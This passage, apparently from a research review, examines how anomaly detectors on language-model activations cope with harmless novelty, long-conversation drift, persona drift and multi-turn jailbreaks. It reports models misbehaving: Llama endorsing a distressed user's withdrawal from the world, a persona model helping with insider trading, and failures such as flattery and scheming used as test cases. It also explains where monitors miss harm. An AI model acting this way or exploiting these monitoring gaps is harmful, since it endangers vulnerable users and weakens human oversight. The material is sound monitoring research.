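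The new text made up more than half of the harmless cases in this test, which lowered the AUROC more than a few unfamiliar cases would have. The false-alarm rates on the new text don't depend on its share of the cases. If 10% of a service's replies were as unfamiliar as this text was to Ministral's detector, the overall false-alarm rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 73%, or about 12% per reply.

Harmless novelty probably doesn't explain the whole fall in AUROC. At the same threshold, FreqMask-KM caught 0% to 29.5% of the harmful cases in this test, compared with 26.4% to 67.5% in the main test. The new harmless text can't have caused this drop, because it affected neither the threshold nor the scores of the harmful cases. Part of the reason may be that the main test weighted the three categories of harm equally, while this one pooled all the cases, so a large category that the detector handles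 badly would count for more. The false-alarm rates therefore measure harmless novelty more cleanly than the AUROCs do.

A detector for models that process both images and text had the same weakness. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examined JailDAM, which learns to reconstruct features of harmless inputs and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. JailDAM separated attacks well from harmless images like those it was fitted to, but it gave harmless medical images, which were not in its fitting data, almost the same scores as attacks. The paper concludes that JailDAM "conflates benign distribution shift with malicious intent".

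Min and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested prompt injection. A trusted set of general instructions didn't work for emails or questions about code, so they used clean prompts from each setting instead. That is practical for an email assistant, which does one kind of work, but less so for a general chatbot, whose users keep bringing new kinds.

### Adjusting the scores with labelled cases

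The adjustment works because harmful cases and new harmless ones are concentrated in different clusters. For each of the six models, Chen and colleagues ranked the clusters by number of harmful cases and listed them from the top until the list covered half of all harmful cases. The list contained two to nine clusters, out of 50 to 200. They did the same for the new harmless text, and that list contained one to three. No cluster appeared on both lists for the same model, so the adjustment can lower scores in the clusters on the harmless list without lowering them in those on the harmful list.

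The adjustment is the rescaling described earlier, which replaces a score s in cluster c with a_c s + b_c. If a cluster has few labelled cases, its a_c and b_c stay close to the values fitted to the whole sample, and a cluster with none uses those values.

If a harmless case in one cluster scores 30 and a harmful case in another scores 20, a threshold of 25 flags only the harmless case. If the adjustment subtracts 15 from scores in the first cluster and adds 10 to scores in the second, the cases score 15 and 30, and the same threshold flags only the harmful one. Adding the same number to every score would still leave the harmless case with the higher score, so the adjustment has to differ between clusters.

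The main results used labels for 1% of the harmful cases and 1% of the new harmless ones (roughly 3,100 and 540 examples), as well as many familiar harmless cases. With these, FreqMask-KM caught between 68.1% and 97.8% of harmful cases, and false alarms on the new text fell to at most 4.1%. LearnedMask-LoRA did better on most models, and its AUROC was slightly higher than the supervised probe's on all six. Even about ten labelled examples of each kind raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89.

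These results are impressive for so few labels, but they weaken the claim that the detector can catch unanticipated harms. The labelled cases came from the same three categories of harm and the same two kinds of new text as the test cases, so the results don't show how the adjusted detector would handle a fourth category of harm or a third kind of harmless text.

The adjusted score also no longer measures only unfamiliarity. When a_c is negative, the detector ranks the most typical cases in that cluster as the most suspicious. This may be the right adjustment for known harms, but only labelled examples of those harms can justify it.

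The adjustment could make an alarm less likely for some unforeseen failures, because it lowers scores in the clusters that contain many ordinary requests for help. A conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user's delusion might well fall into one of those clusters, since it looks much like a friendly, helpful chat.

An operator could avoid needing labeled harmful examples by adding new harmless cases to the trusted set, as Feng and colleagues suggest. But this only helps with kinds of novelty the operator has already seen. Chen and colleagues don't recommend using detectors like theirs on their own. They warn that an operator who gets too many false alarms may loosen the threshold and miss more real harm.

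### Failures left out of training

Feng and colleagues tested more directly whether an anomaly detector helps with unforeseen failures. They trained a guard model, a safety classifier that reads conversations, on labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, but left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming, and lies about using software tools.

The guard model alone caught an average of 39% of these failures at a low false-alarm rate on familiar harmless conversations. Adding two anomaly detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and one on perplexity, raised this to 45%, a larger gain than from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.

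This is better evidence for the basic idea than a high AUROC on blunt requests, because it shows that measuring unfamiliarity can add something to a classifier trained on known harms. But the combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures, and the threshold did not account for unfamiliar harmless conversations. The flattery in the test was also easy to spot in one respect, because each conversation ended with an extremely flattering reply to an ordinary prompt. A chatbot that agrees a little more at every turn may never produce a reply that stands out so clearly.

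## How harmless long contexts change activations

Chen and colleagues' detectors flagged ordinary requests because the subject or format was new. A long conversation might cause similar false alarms just by being long, or because earlier messages have changed how the model processes the latest one. A detector fitted to short chats could flag turn 40 of an ordinary discussion about gardening. The risk depends on how much activations change when nothing is wrong. Researchers have measured this change in several ways, but mostly without running an anomaly detector, so the implications for detection are partly inferred.

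### A "factuality" direction that reversed

At Google DeepMind, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed one feature of a model's activations through whole conversations. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once with "yes" filled in as the answer and once with "no". They recorded the residual stream at the answer token and fitted a simple classifier to find the direction that best separated true answers from false ones. If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, then

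margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)], summed over the questions.

The margin is positive when true answers lie further along the "factuality" direction than false ones, and negative when the order is reversed.

In the first test, a user told the model that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then got two questions wrong on purpose. After these three turns, the margin on new questions was negative. An "ethics" direction found the same way also reversed.

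The direction may have tracked only which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it with opposite-day versions of the questions in the training data, so that it had to separate true from false whether or not the game was on. They then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, the user and the model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a role play about chakras, the model ends up describing itself as a god.

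The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The share of questions Gemma answered correctly changed in a similar way.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
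| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think that the activations follow the role the model is playing, and that a story labelled as fiction doesn't change that role much.

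### What this means for a fixed picture of normal

A monitor should probably flag the serious failure in the chakras conversation but not the harmless opposite-day game. The original direction, fitted without any opposite-day examples, reversed in both, so an alarm triggered by that reversal would also go off during the game.

A fixed baseline could also make a detector miss anomalies. After the chakras conversation, activations for false claims about chakras lie on the side of the direction where those for true claims lay at the start, so a detector fitted to short, truthful chats might not flag them. Testing the model with general-knowledge questions wouldn't help much, since it still got 95% of them right.

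These are inferences, because Lampinen and colleagues did not compute anomaly scores. The reversal is along one direction among thousands and may add little to the total distance from the trusted set. They also tested only a few conversations, and the effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

Detectors built on sparse autoencoders may have the same problem. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that activations correlate strongly with recent context and that their statistics change through a text, whereas standard autoencoders treat tokens as independent. A feature may represent something different 40 turns into a conversation than it does in the trusted set.

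### Padding that shifts activations

*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. The task was labelling online comments as threats, insults and so on, and the model was Gemma 2 2B. GEPA rewrites the written instruction, prompt tuning adds learned vectors to the input, and prefix tuning adds them at every layer. To separate the effect of extra text from the effect of useful content, the study included a control prompt of matched length, with padding that had not been optimised for the task.

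For each comment x, the shift in activations is

δ(x) = h_new(x) − h_original(x),

where h is the residual stream at the prompt's last token. The table compares the direction of the new activations with that of the original ones. The last two columns show how much of the squared shift is common to all comments, which is ‖average δ‖² ÷ average ‖δ‖².

| Change to the prompt | Cosine at layer 18 | Cosine at layer 18 after subtracting averages | Common share at layer 6 | Common share at layer 18 |
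|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.961 | 0.845 | 94.8% | 48.4% |
| GEPA | 0.902 | 0.702 | 96.1% | 63.6% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.830 | 0.473 | 96.7% | 56.9% |
| Prefix tuning | 0.497 | 0.155 | 98.1% | 67.6% |

Padding moved the activations least, but its shift had a similar structure to the others, with a large common part early on and more variation between comments later. Padding also made the model worse at the task, while GEPA moved the activations further and improved the model's performance, so the size of the shift didn't indicate whether the model was working well.

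The researchers also trained a linear probe to read the correct labels from the original activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on those activations, but between 0.16 and 0.73 on activations from the three adapted versions. Retraining it on each version brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.80, so the information was still present, but in a different form. Padding also lowered the original probe's score, which may help explain why probes trained on short texts do badly on long ones.

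Aleksandrov and colleagues then tested which part of the shift affects the output. They ran the model with the original prompt and added the average shift to its activations. For both GEPA and prefix tuning, this recovered about 2% of the improvement in the task score, no more than a random vector of the same size did.

Adding the shift for the particular comment worked much better. Here they compared the adapted versions with one another and measured

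R = 1 − KL(target, patched) ÷ KL(target, source).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The source is the version the researchers altered, the target is the version they wanted it to match, and "patched" means the source after the alteration. If R is 1, the patched model predicts the next token exactly as the target does. R was 0.917 between GEPA and prompt tuning and 0.832 between GEPA and prefix tuning.

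R is high partly because the patch copies the target's activations at one layer and position. The comparison with the average shift is more informative. That shift made up most of the squared distance in early layers, but adding it did almost nothing to reproduce the improvement. A detector that measures plain distance could therefore respond mainly to a change that has little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

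The experiment used one small model and one classification task, with no conversations. The padding lowered performance, so it wasn't entirely harmless. But the experiment shows that activations can change, and a probe can fail, even when the model hasn't acquired a new way of doing the task.

### Real conversations and filler

Length accounts for only part of the change. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At several points they copied the session so far, asked the model an unrelated question there and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how well it kept the usual manner of an AI assistant.

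In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points differently after real work than after filler. For example, one model said after filler that it had no favourite programming language, but after the real session it chose Python. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the change didn't depend on one particular history.

The average size of the effect across all 57 sessions is less certain, because five families of automatic judges disagreed even about its direction. The study measured replies rather than activations, but if a model gives reliably different answers to the same question, its activations must differ too. Padding a trusted set with filler text to match conversation length would therefore leave out some of the change that ordinary work produces.

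### Whether the change levels off

If harmless change keeps growing, a trusted set of 40-turn conversations says little about turn 80. If it levels off, the same set could serve for much longer conversations. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found signs of levelling off, although they measured the models' output distributions, not their activations. At each turn they calculated the divergence

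D_t = KL(q_t, p_t),

where q_t is the tested model's distribution over the next tokens and p_t is that of GPT-4.1, given the same history.

In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a chattier style. In another, they played customers who wanted to book flights or buy products. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated but didn't keep rising. The researchers fitted

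D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t,

which predicts no further change on average when D_t = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B on the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so this level was about 20.4. It fell to 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its instructions. Reminders lowered the divergence in most of their comparisons, but on this task they raised the estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

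Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a force that pulls the model back. However, a series that fluctuates randomly around a constant has a b of −1, close to the −1.05 they found for the 70B model. So there may have been little drift to begin with, rather than drift that stopped. Either way, eight to ten turns are too few to tell what happens by turn 40.

Ding and colleagues used much longer sessions and also found no steady build-up. On average, the difference in manner was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. This makes a plateau more plausible, but again only for what the models write. Many different activations can lead to the same output, so activations could keep changing after the output has settled.

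### Matching on length

The simplest way to make a trusted set fairer is to compare long conversations with other long conversations. As an invented example, suppose anomaly scores follow bell curves, and harmless three-turn chats average 20 with a standard deviation of 2. By turn 40, harmless chats average 30 and chats that have gone off course average 36, both with a standard deviation of 4. The operator wants a false-alarm rate of 5% at the turn being scored, so the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average of the trusted scores.

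| Trusted set | Threshold | Harmless chats flagged at turn 40 | Off-course chats flagged at turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-turn chats | 23.3 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 40-turn chats | 36.6 | 5% | 44% |

Before matching, the detector flags nearly every long chat, which is why it seems to catch everything. Comparing off-course chats at turn 40 with harmless ones at turn 3 would also give an AUROC of almost 1.0, but this would fall to 0.86 if the harmless chats were at turn 40 too.

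Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested anomaly scores based on activations from a small Qwen model, using single texts of up to 512 tokens. One score, which combines the spread of activations with their drift across layers, had an AUROC of 0.919 for telling spam from ordinary text messages. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. Matching by length also lowered the score's AUROC on jailbreaks, from 0.836 to 0.455. But it raised the jailbreak AUROC of another score, a Mahalanobis distance on nine summaries of how activations change between layers, from 0.765 to 0.850, so length had been hiding some of the signal.

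Length can distort tests on whole conversations even more. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict which of 7,525 simulated multi-turn attacks would succeed, using text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of each message) rather than the attacked model's activations. The AUROC was 0.991, but failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When all conversations were cut to six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700. They recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths, which would be sensible for activation monitors too.

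Matching discards cases that have no counterpart of similar length, and in part of Saghir's analysis only 30% of the spam data remained. Matching also doesn't fix a score that ranks cases in the wrong order. On hate speech of matched length, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.444, while a classifier trained on labels reached 0.644 using the same nine summaries. The hateful messages were closer together than the ordinary ones, so many of them were also closer to the trusted average.

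A conversation may also be long because it is going wrong, as when someone caught up in a delusion talks to a chatbot for hundreds of messages. If the trusted set contains other conversations of that length that nobody has checked carefully, some of them may have gone wrong in the same way.

### Matching on turn number and topic

Forty turns of small talk may contain a few thousand tokens, while forty turns about pasted contracts may contain hundreds of thousands. Turn number and length in tokens can affect the activations differently, so an operator should match on both.

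Topic also affects activations. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) fitted a detector to a model's activations to find messages that don't belong to the current conversation, and reports that it worked well in an exploratory test. A safety monitor may therefore raise an alarm when a user switches from tax to holiday plans. Matching on topic would compare the new turns with trusted conversations about holidays.

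Matching long chats by topic requires an enormous trusted set. Only about 1% of Bing's early chats had 50 or more messages. At that rate, an operator who wanted 200 such chats on each of 50 equally common topics would have to collect about a million chats, and someone would have to check the 10,000 long ones. Chats on a new topic would still have no match in the trusted set.

Matching too closely can also hide the failure. If the monitor compares a conversation about a world-saving mathematical discovery only with others on that subject, excessive encouragement might look normal. Matching on broad topics that the operator chooses in advance would be better than searching for the most similar conversations.

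### Normalising by position

Instead of looking for matching conversations, an operator can subtract the average effect of position. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the activation vector at position t in text c into four parts:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}.

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions, and pos_t is the average at position t minus μ. The third part, ctx_c, is the average for the text minus μ, and the last is the remainder. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) also estimates the effect of position by averaging over many texts. A detector could subtract μ + pos_t from each activation vector before scoring it, so that a conversation would no longer get a high anomaly score just because it had reached token 50,000.

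The padding experiment gives a rough idea of how much subtracting the average shift might help. The subtraction would remove 94.8% of the squared shift caused by padding at layer 6, but only 48.4% at layer 18. The rest varies from one input to another. Many detectors read middle or late layers, where this correction would leave much of the shift in place.

A fuller correction also estimates the spread separately at each position. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which looks for failures in models that control robots, reports that separate Mahalanobis distances for each token position work better. Those models' tokens have a fixed layout, but token 5,000 of a chat may be part of a recipe in one conversation and the end of a user's complaint in another. If most of the long conversations in the trusted set are about coding, pos_t will also contain some of the effect of coding, and subtracting it could make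 a long conversation about grief look more anomalous.

### Comparing a conversation with its own beginning

Using a conversation's early turns as its trusted set avoids the need to find matching conversations, but ordinary conversations drift far from their early turns. *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (2026) used text embeddings to measure how far later turns were from the average of the first two. The average distance was 0.698 for normal turns and 0.879 for irrelevant turns that the researchers had inserted. Distance distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.828, but normal turns were still, on average, about 79% as far away as irrelevant ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) includes a similar comparison with the user's opening request and treats it as too weak to trigger an intervention by itself.

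One improvement is to compare how far the conversation's activations have moved since its early turns with how far they usually move in harmless conversations by the same turn. This allows for normal movement, but it again requires long trusted conversations.

This kind of adjustment doesn't help if the early turns are bad. A user might open with a jailbreak, or paste in a transcript from a previous session that went wrong. Later turns would look normal as long as the conversation stayed equally bad. Ding and colleagues' results point to a related problem, because some models changed their manner almost as soon as a coding session began.

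The fault can also begin immediately and unintentionally. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older models on 100-turn tasks such as tracking a budget or warehouse stock. The models answered about 60% of the questions correctly over turns 1 to 5 but only about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions didn't get harder. When a correct summary of the current state replaced the conversation history, accuracy stayed between 65% and 71% over turns 21 to 100.

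Şenol had planned to use the conversations with constant difficulty to define normal behaviour, but accuracy collapsed in those too. The monitors in this study used measures of answer quality, not activations, but an activation monitor would have the same problem with its baseline. If an operator built a trusted set from long budget conversations that no user had complained about, many of those conversations might contain wrong totals.

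A partial remedy is to compare the first few turns with a set of trusted openings, which are plentiful and quick to check, before using those turns as a baseline for the rest of the conversation. This would catch an opening that looks unusual, such as a crude jailbreak, but would probably miss one in which the model is slightly too agreeable from the first reply.

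## Activation drift ahead of harmful replies

An alarm gives useful warning only if the model's activations change before the first harmful reply, and in a way that is rare in ordinary conversations. Several studies from 2026 tracked activations while a conversation or a single reply went wrong. In each, the researchers chose the warning signal in advance, using either a direction with a known meaning or a classifier trained on data labelled for harm. Their results can show that a detectable signal exists, but not that a detector fitted only to trusted conversations would find it.

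### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, but the same models can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) say a model shows persona drift when it slips out of its assistant character and behaves in harmful or bizarre ways. To measure this drift, they looked for a direction in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

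The researchers began with 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts). Under each prompt, the models answered 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model checked whether each reply expressed the role. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the accepted replies, usually at the middle layer, to get a vector for the role. They did the same for replies that the models gave as themselves.

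The Assistant Axis is the difference

v = μ_assistant − μ_roles,

where μ_assistant is the average for normal replies and μ_roles is the average of the vectors for roles that the model fully played. If v is scaled to length 1 and h is the average activation vector of a new reply, the reply's position on the axis is h · v. A lower value means that the model is further from its usual character.

The data gave some support for this choice of direction. Lu and colleagues found that the role vectors varied most along much the same direction in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and reviewer at the other, close to the normal assistant. Still, the axis is a signal they chose before applying it to conversations.

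### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user, in 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted to much lower values on average whichever model played the user, even though the user wasn't trying to jailbreak them.

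The researchers then tested how well the user's latest message predicts the model's position in its next reply. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into text embeddings and fitted a regression. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position was more assistant-like after requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations, and less so after emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

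This would be unexpected if drift built up slowly inside the model regardless of what the user typed. The average decline may instead occur because users' messages become more emotional or probing as the conversation goes on. The earlier conversation still matters, but partly because it influences what the user writes next.

Much of the position can be predicted from the text of one message, so it is unclear how much a monitor gains by reading the activations. A user who opens with a message about grief may also move the model to a low position at once and cause a false alarm.

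The dependence on recent messages also means that a model can recover. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position dropped. The position rose again as the user asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but by the time the user asked how to get a fake passport, its position was back in the normal range and it refused in half of the repeated runs.

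### Whether a low position precedes harm

To link drift to harm, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to produce 2,750 different first turns. After each one, they asked 440 harmful questions, one at a time, as the second turn and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer. The further the model's position was from the assistant in the first turn, the more often it answered harmfully in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers (the correlation squared).

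Here the activations change one turn before the harmful reply. However, the role came from an explicit instruction, and the second message was an openly harmful question. The test measured how willing a model is to help once it has left its usual character, not whether a conversation will go wrong by itself.

Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers, so being far from that end may be close to necessary for this kind of harm, but it isn't sufficient. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A threshold on the axis might therefore catch most harmful replies and still flag a large share of harmless therapy-like conversations.

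The clearest example of a slow decline is a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress. The user expressed a growing attachment to the model. Llama was cautious at first, but later claimed that it had never interacted with anyone like the user. Its position on the axis slowly fell. Towards the end, the user no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed this and failed to recognise a mental health emergency.

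The decline began well before the worst reply, as an early alarm would require. But this is a single case that the researchers used to illustrate the problem, and they had not set an alarm threshold beforehand, so it can't be used to measure a lead time. The lead time would also depend on which reply counts as the first harmful one, since Llama's claim to a special relationship was arguably harmful already.

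There is some evidence that the position helps cause the behaviour. Lu and colleagues developed a correction called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

Capping raises the position to a floor τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a persona by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. When the researchers replayed the distress conversation with capping, Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

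The best floor was roughly the average position of normal assistant replies. That is acceptable for a correction that barely affects good replies, but an alarm with the same threshold would go off on about half of all normal replies.

Ding and colleagues also found that a model's position on the axis can be normal when its behaviour isn't. They took Qwen 3 32B after a long coding session, when its manner had changed, and pushed its activations at one layer back towards the assistant end. The position recovered, but the judge's score for assistant-like manner fell slightly, by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This doesn't necessarily contradict the capping result, which concerned harmful replies and needed changes at several layers.

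An open-ended detector could miss this kind of drift. The main directions along which personas differ account for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions that normally vary a lot, so a move along the axis may barely raise the score. As with the budget that the model approved without checking, the change is easy to detect only if one already knows which direction to measure.

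### Warning before a jailbreak succeeds

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measured lead time directly. They studied jailbreaks in which a user approaches a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking messages. To decide when the harm begins, three safety classifiers rate each reply separately. The compliance point c is the first turn at which at least two of them label the reply harmful. If the first alarm comes at turn d, then

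lead = c − d.

SafeDream reads the conversation just before each reply, so a service could hold back the first harmful reply even with a lead of zero. A lead of one gives the service an extra turn.

The detector takes 3,584 activations from layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B and reduces them to 69 numbers. Five of these measure the position along directions related to refusing harmful requests, and the detector learns the other 64 from labelled conversations. A small network turns the 69 numbers into a risk score for the turn. The detector then keeps a running total, known as a cumulative sum:

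G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ).

Λ_t is the risk score expressed as log-odds, and κ is its average in harmless conversations. Suppose an alarm goes off when the running total of Λ_t − κ reaches 3. Starting from zero, three successive turns that are each 1 above average set it off. A single turn 2 above average doesn't, and two more turns, each 1 below average, bring the total back to zero.

If the total is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream also simulates the next three turns. A second network predicts how the 69 numbers would change if the user continued with messages drawn from known attacks or with harmless messages. It runs eight simulations of each kind. SafeDream raises the alarm early if the simulated risk rises much more with the attack messages than with the harmless ones.

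| Benchmark | Average lead | False-alarm rate per conversation | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 turns | 7.9% | 88.7% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 turns | 6.6% | 91.8% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 turns | 8.0% | 89.7% |

WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text of each reply separately, had an average lead of −0.53 turns on XGuard-Train, so its alarms usually came too late. SafeDream's lead of about one turn is enough to block a reply automatically but leaves little time for a person to review the conversation. The conversations were short, averaging about five turns on XGuard-Train, so a much longer lead was hardly possible.

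The lead also depends heavily on what counts as harm. If a reply counts as harmful when any one of three classifiers labels it so, the compliance point comes earlier and SafeDream's average lead on XGuard-Train falls to −1.53, meaning that the warning comes after that point on average. If all three must label the reply harmful, the average lead rises to 1.54. SafeDream had a longer lead than the four competing methods in this comparison under every definition.

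A detector can easily achieve a longer lead if it is allowed more false alarms. One that flagged every conversation at the first message would have the longest possible lead. When Yan and colleagues removed the cumulative sum, the average lead on XGuard-Train rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but the false-alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%.

Real false-alarm rates could be higher than those in the table. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations to match the attacks in topic and length, so the detector can't rely on topic. But the researchers replaced any conversation in which one of the three classifiers flagged a reply, which may have removed the harmless conversations that are hardest to classify. The detector might also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) similarly reports that harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro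 made jailbreak detectors that use gradients instead of activations look better than they were on realistic traffic.

SafeDream needs many labelled attacks as well as harmless conversations for training, so it is a supervised detector of known kinds of attack. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it may need retraining for new families of attack. A conversation in which a chatbot slowly encourages a delusion, with no attacker involved, would be quite different from anything in its training data.

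Even for known attacks, the signal may be weak when a warning would be most useful. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that directions in the activations separated harmful from harmless content much better in the middle and late turns of an attack than in the early ones. Activations from the full conversation gave the best separation, which supports monitoring the accumulated conversation state. But one explanation the paper offers for the improvement in later turns is that the messages are more explicit, and a text filter might catch those too.

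### Warning within a single reply

A reply can also start out harmless and become harmful a few sentences later. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitored the activations of four open models as they wrote. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the activations often looked much like those for harmless prompts, but they moved towards the region for malicious requests during the reply.

For each new token, TrajGuard calculates

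r = d_benign − d_malicious,

where the two terms are Mahalanobis distances from the activations for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. It averages r over eight layers and a window of eight tokens, smooths the result and waits until it has stayed above a threshold for three tokens in a row. The service then pauses the reply and asks the model itself to judge whether the text so far is safe.

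For most attacks, TrajGuard stopped the reply after 18 to 33 tokens (roughly a sentence or two). It took about 86 tokens to stop DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction. These figures count from the start of the reply, so they don't measure how much harmful text had already appeared. In a chat service that shows text as the model writes it, the user might have seen some of that text.

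On harmless prompts, the activation score alone falsely flagged 18.4% of Vicuna 7B's replies. Adding the model's own judgement as a second step reduced this to about 1%. However, the second step relies on the model detecting harm in its own text. In the distress conversation, Llama had already failed to detect an emergency, so it might also fail to detect the harm in its reply.

The first term of the score, d_benign, is a plain anomaly score that needs only harmless data. The second term requires examples of malicious requests, so TrajGuard also uses a signal chosen in advance. An unusual but harmless reply may be far from both reference regions, so the two distances largely cancel out. A detector fitted only to trusted data lacks this protection.

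*AERIC* (2026) comes closer to predicting harm before it appears. It trains a classifier on replies in which annotators marked where the harmful text begins. If that point is o, the training label is 1 for every position t with

0 ≤ o − t ≤ H,

where H is how far ahead the monitor should look. The classifier therefore learns to recognise that harmful text is about to begin, even if everything so far is acceptable. A separate classifier lowers the alarm on replies that are emotionally intense but safe, because a monitor that looked only for approaching harm could flag good advice to someone in distress. The same idea could work over turns instead of tokens, but someone would first have to label the onset of harm in many long conversations.

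### How bad states develop over turns

The best time to raise an alarm depends on whether a bad state builds up slowly or appears suddenly and stays. The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues collected suggest that a model's manner, at least, changes suddenly and stays changed. In one session, they started at the coding agent's first step and tracked how much its manner differed between real work and filler.

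Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 points lower after the first step. Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference at step 5 but a gap of 0.68 by step 25, while the gap for Opus 4.1 stayed near zero for all 1,500 steps. Newer models differed as much in a later test across ten sessions, where the average gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Once a model's manner had changed, shortening the history didn't reliably restore it. Across 169 places where a coding tool had replaced earlier work with a summary, the average gap changed by only 0.03 points. A short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI and demonstrated a terse reply brought nearly all the models back to an assistant-like manner. A few ordinary messages also had a large effect in the information broker's recovery.

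If harmful states begin equally early, an alarm could in principle go off hundreds of turns before the harm. But the early state is usually harmless, as when a model names a favourite programming language. A detector that flagged this change would warn well in advance in the few sessions that later went wrong, but would raise false alarms in most of the others.

Some conversations seem to move gradually towards a typical end state. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They tracked the text embeddings of the replies, not the models' activations. When two copies of the same model debated, the replies started in a region shared by all the models and moved towards one typical of that model. They call these regions attractors, a term from physics for states that a system tends to settle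 into.

Their measure of how distinct the regions are is weaker evidence than it seems. For each model, they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies by the spread of its own, and treated any result above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups equals

spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their centres)².

Dividing this by the spread of A always gives at least 1, and two groups with identical distributions would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Two other results are more convincing. Selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them with different random seeds, and distinct regions also appeared when the models had no side to defend.

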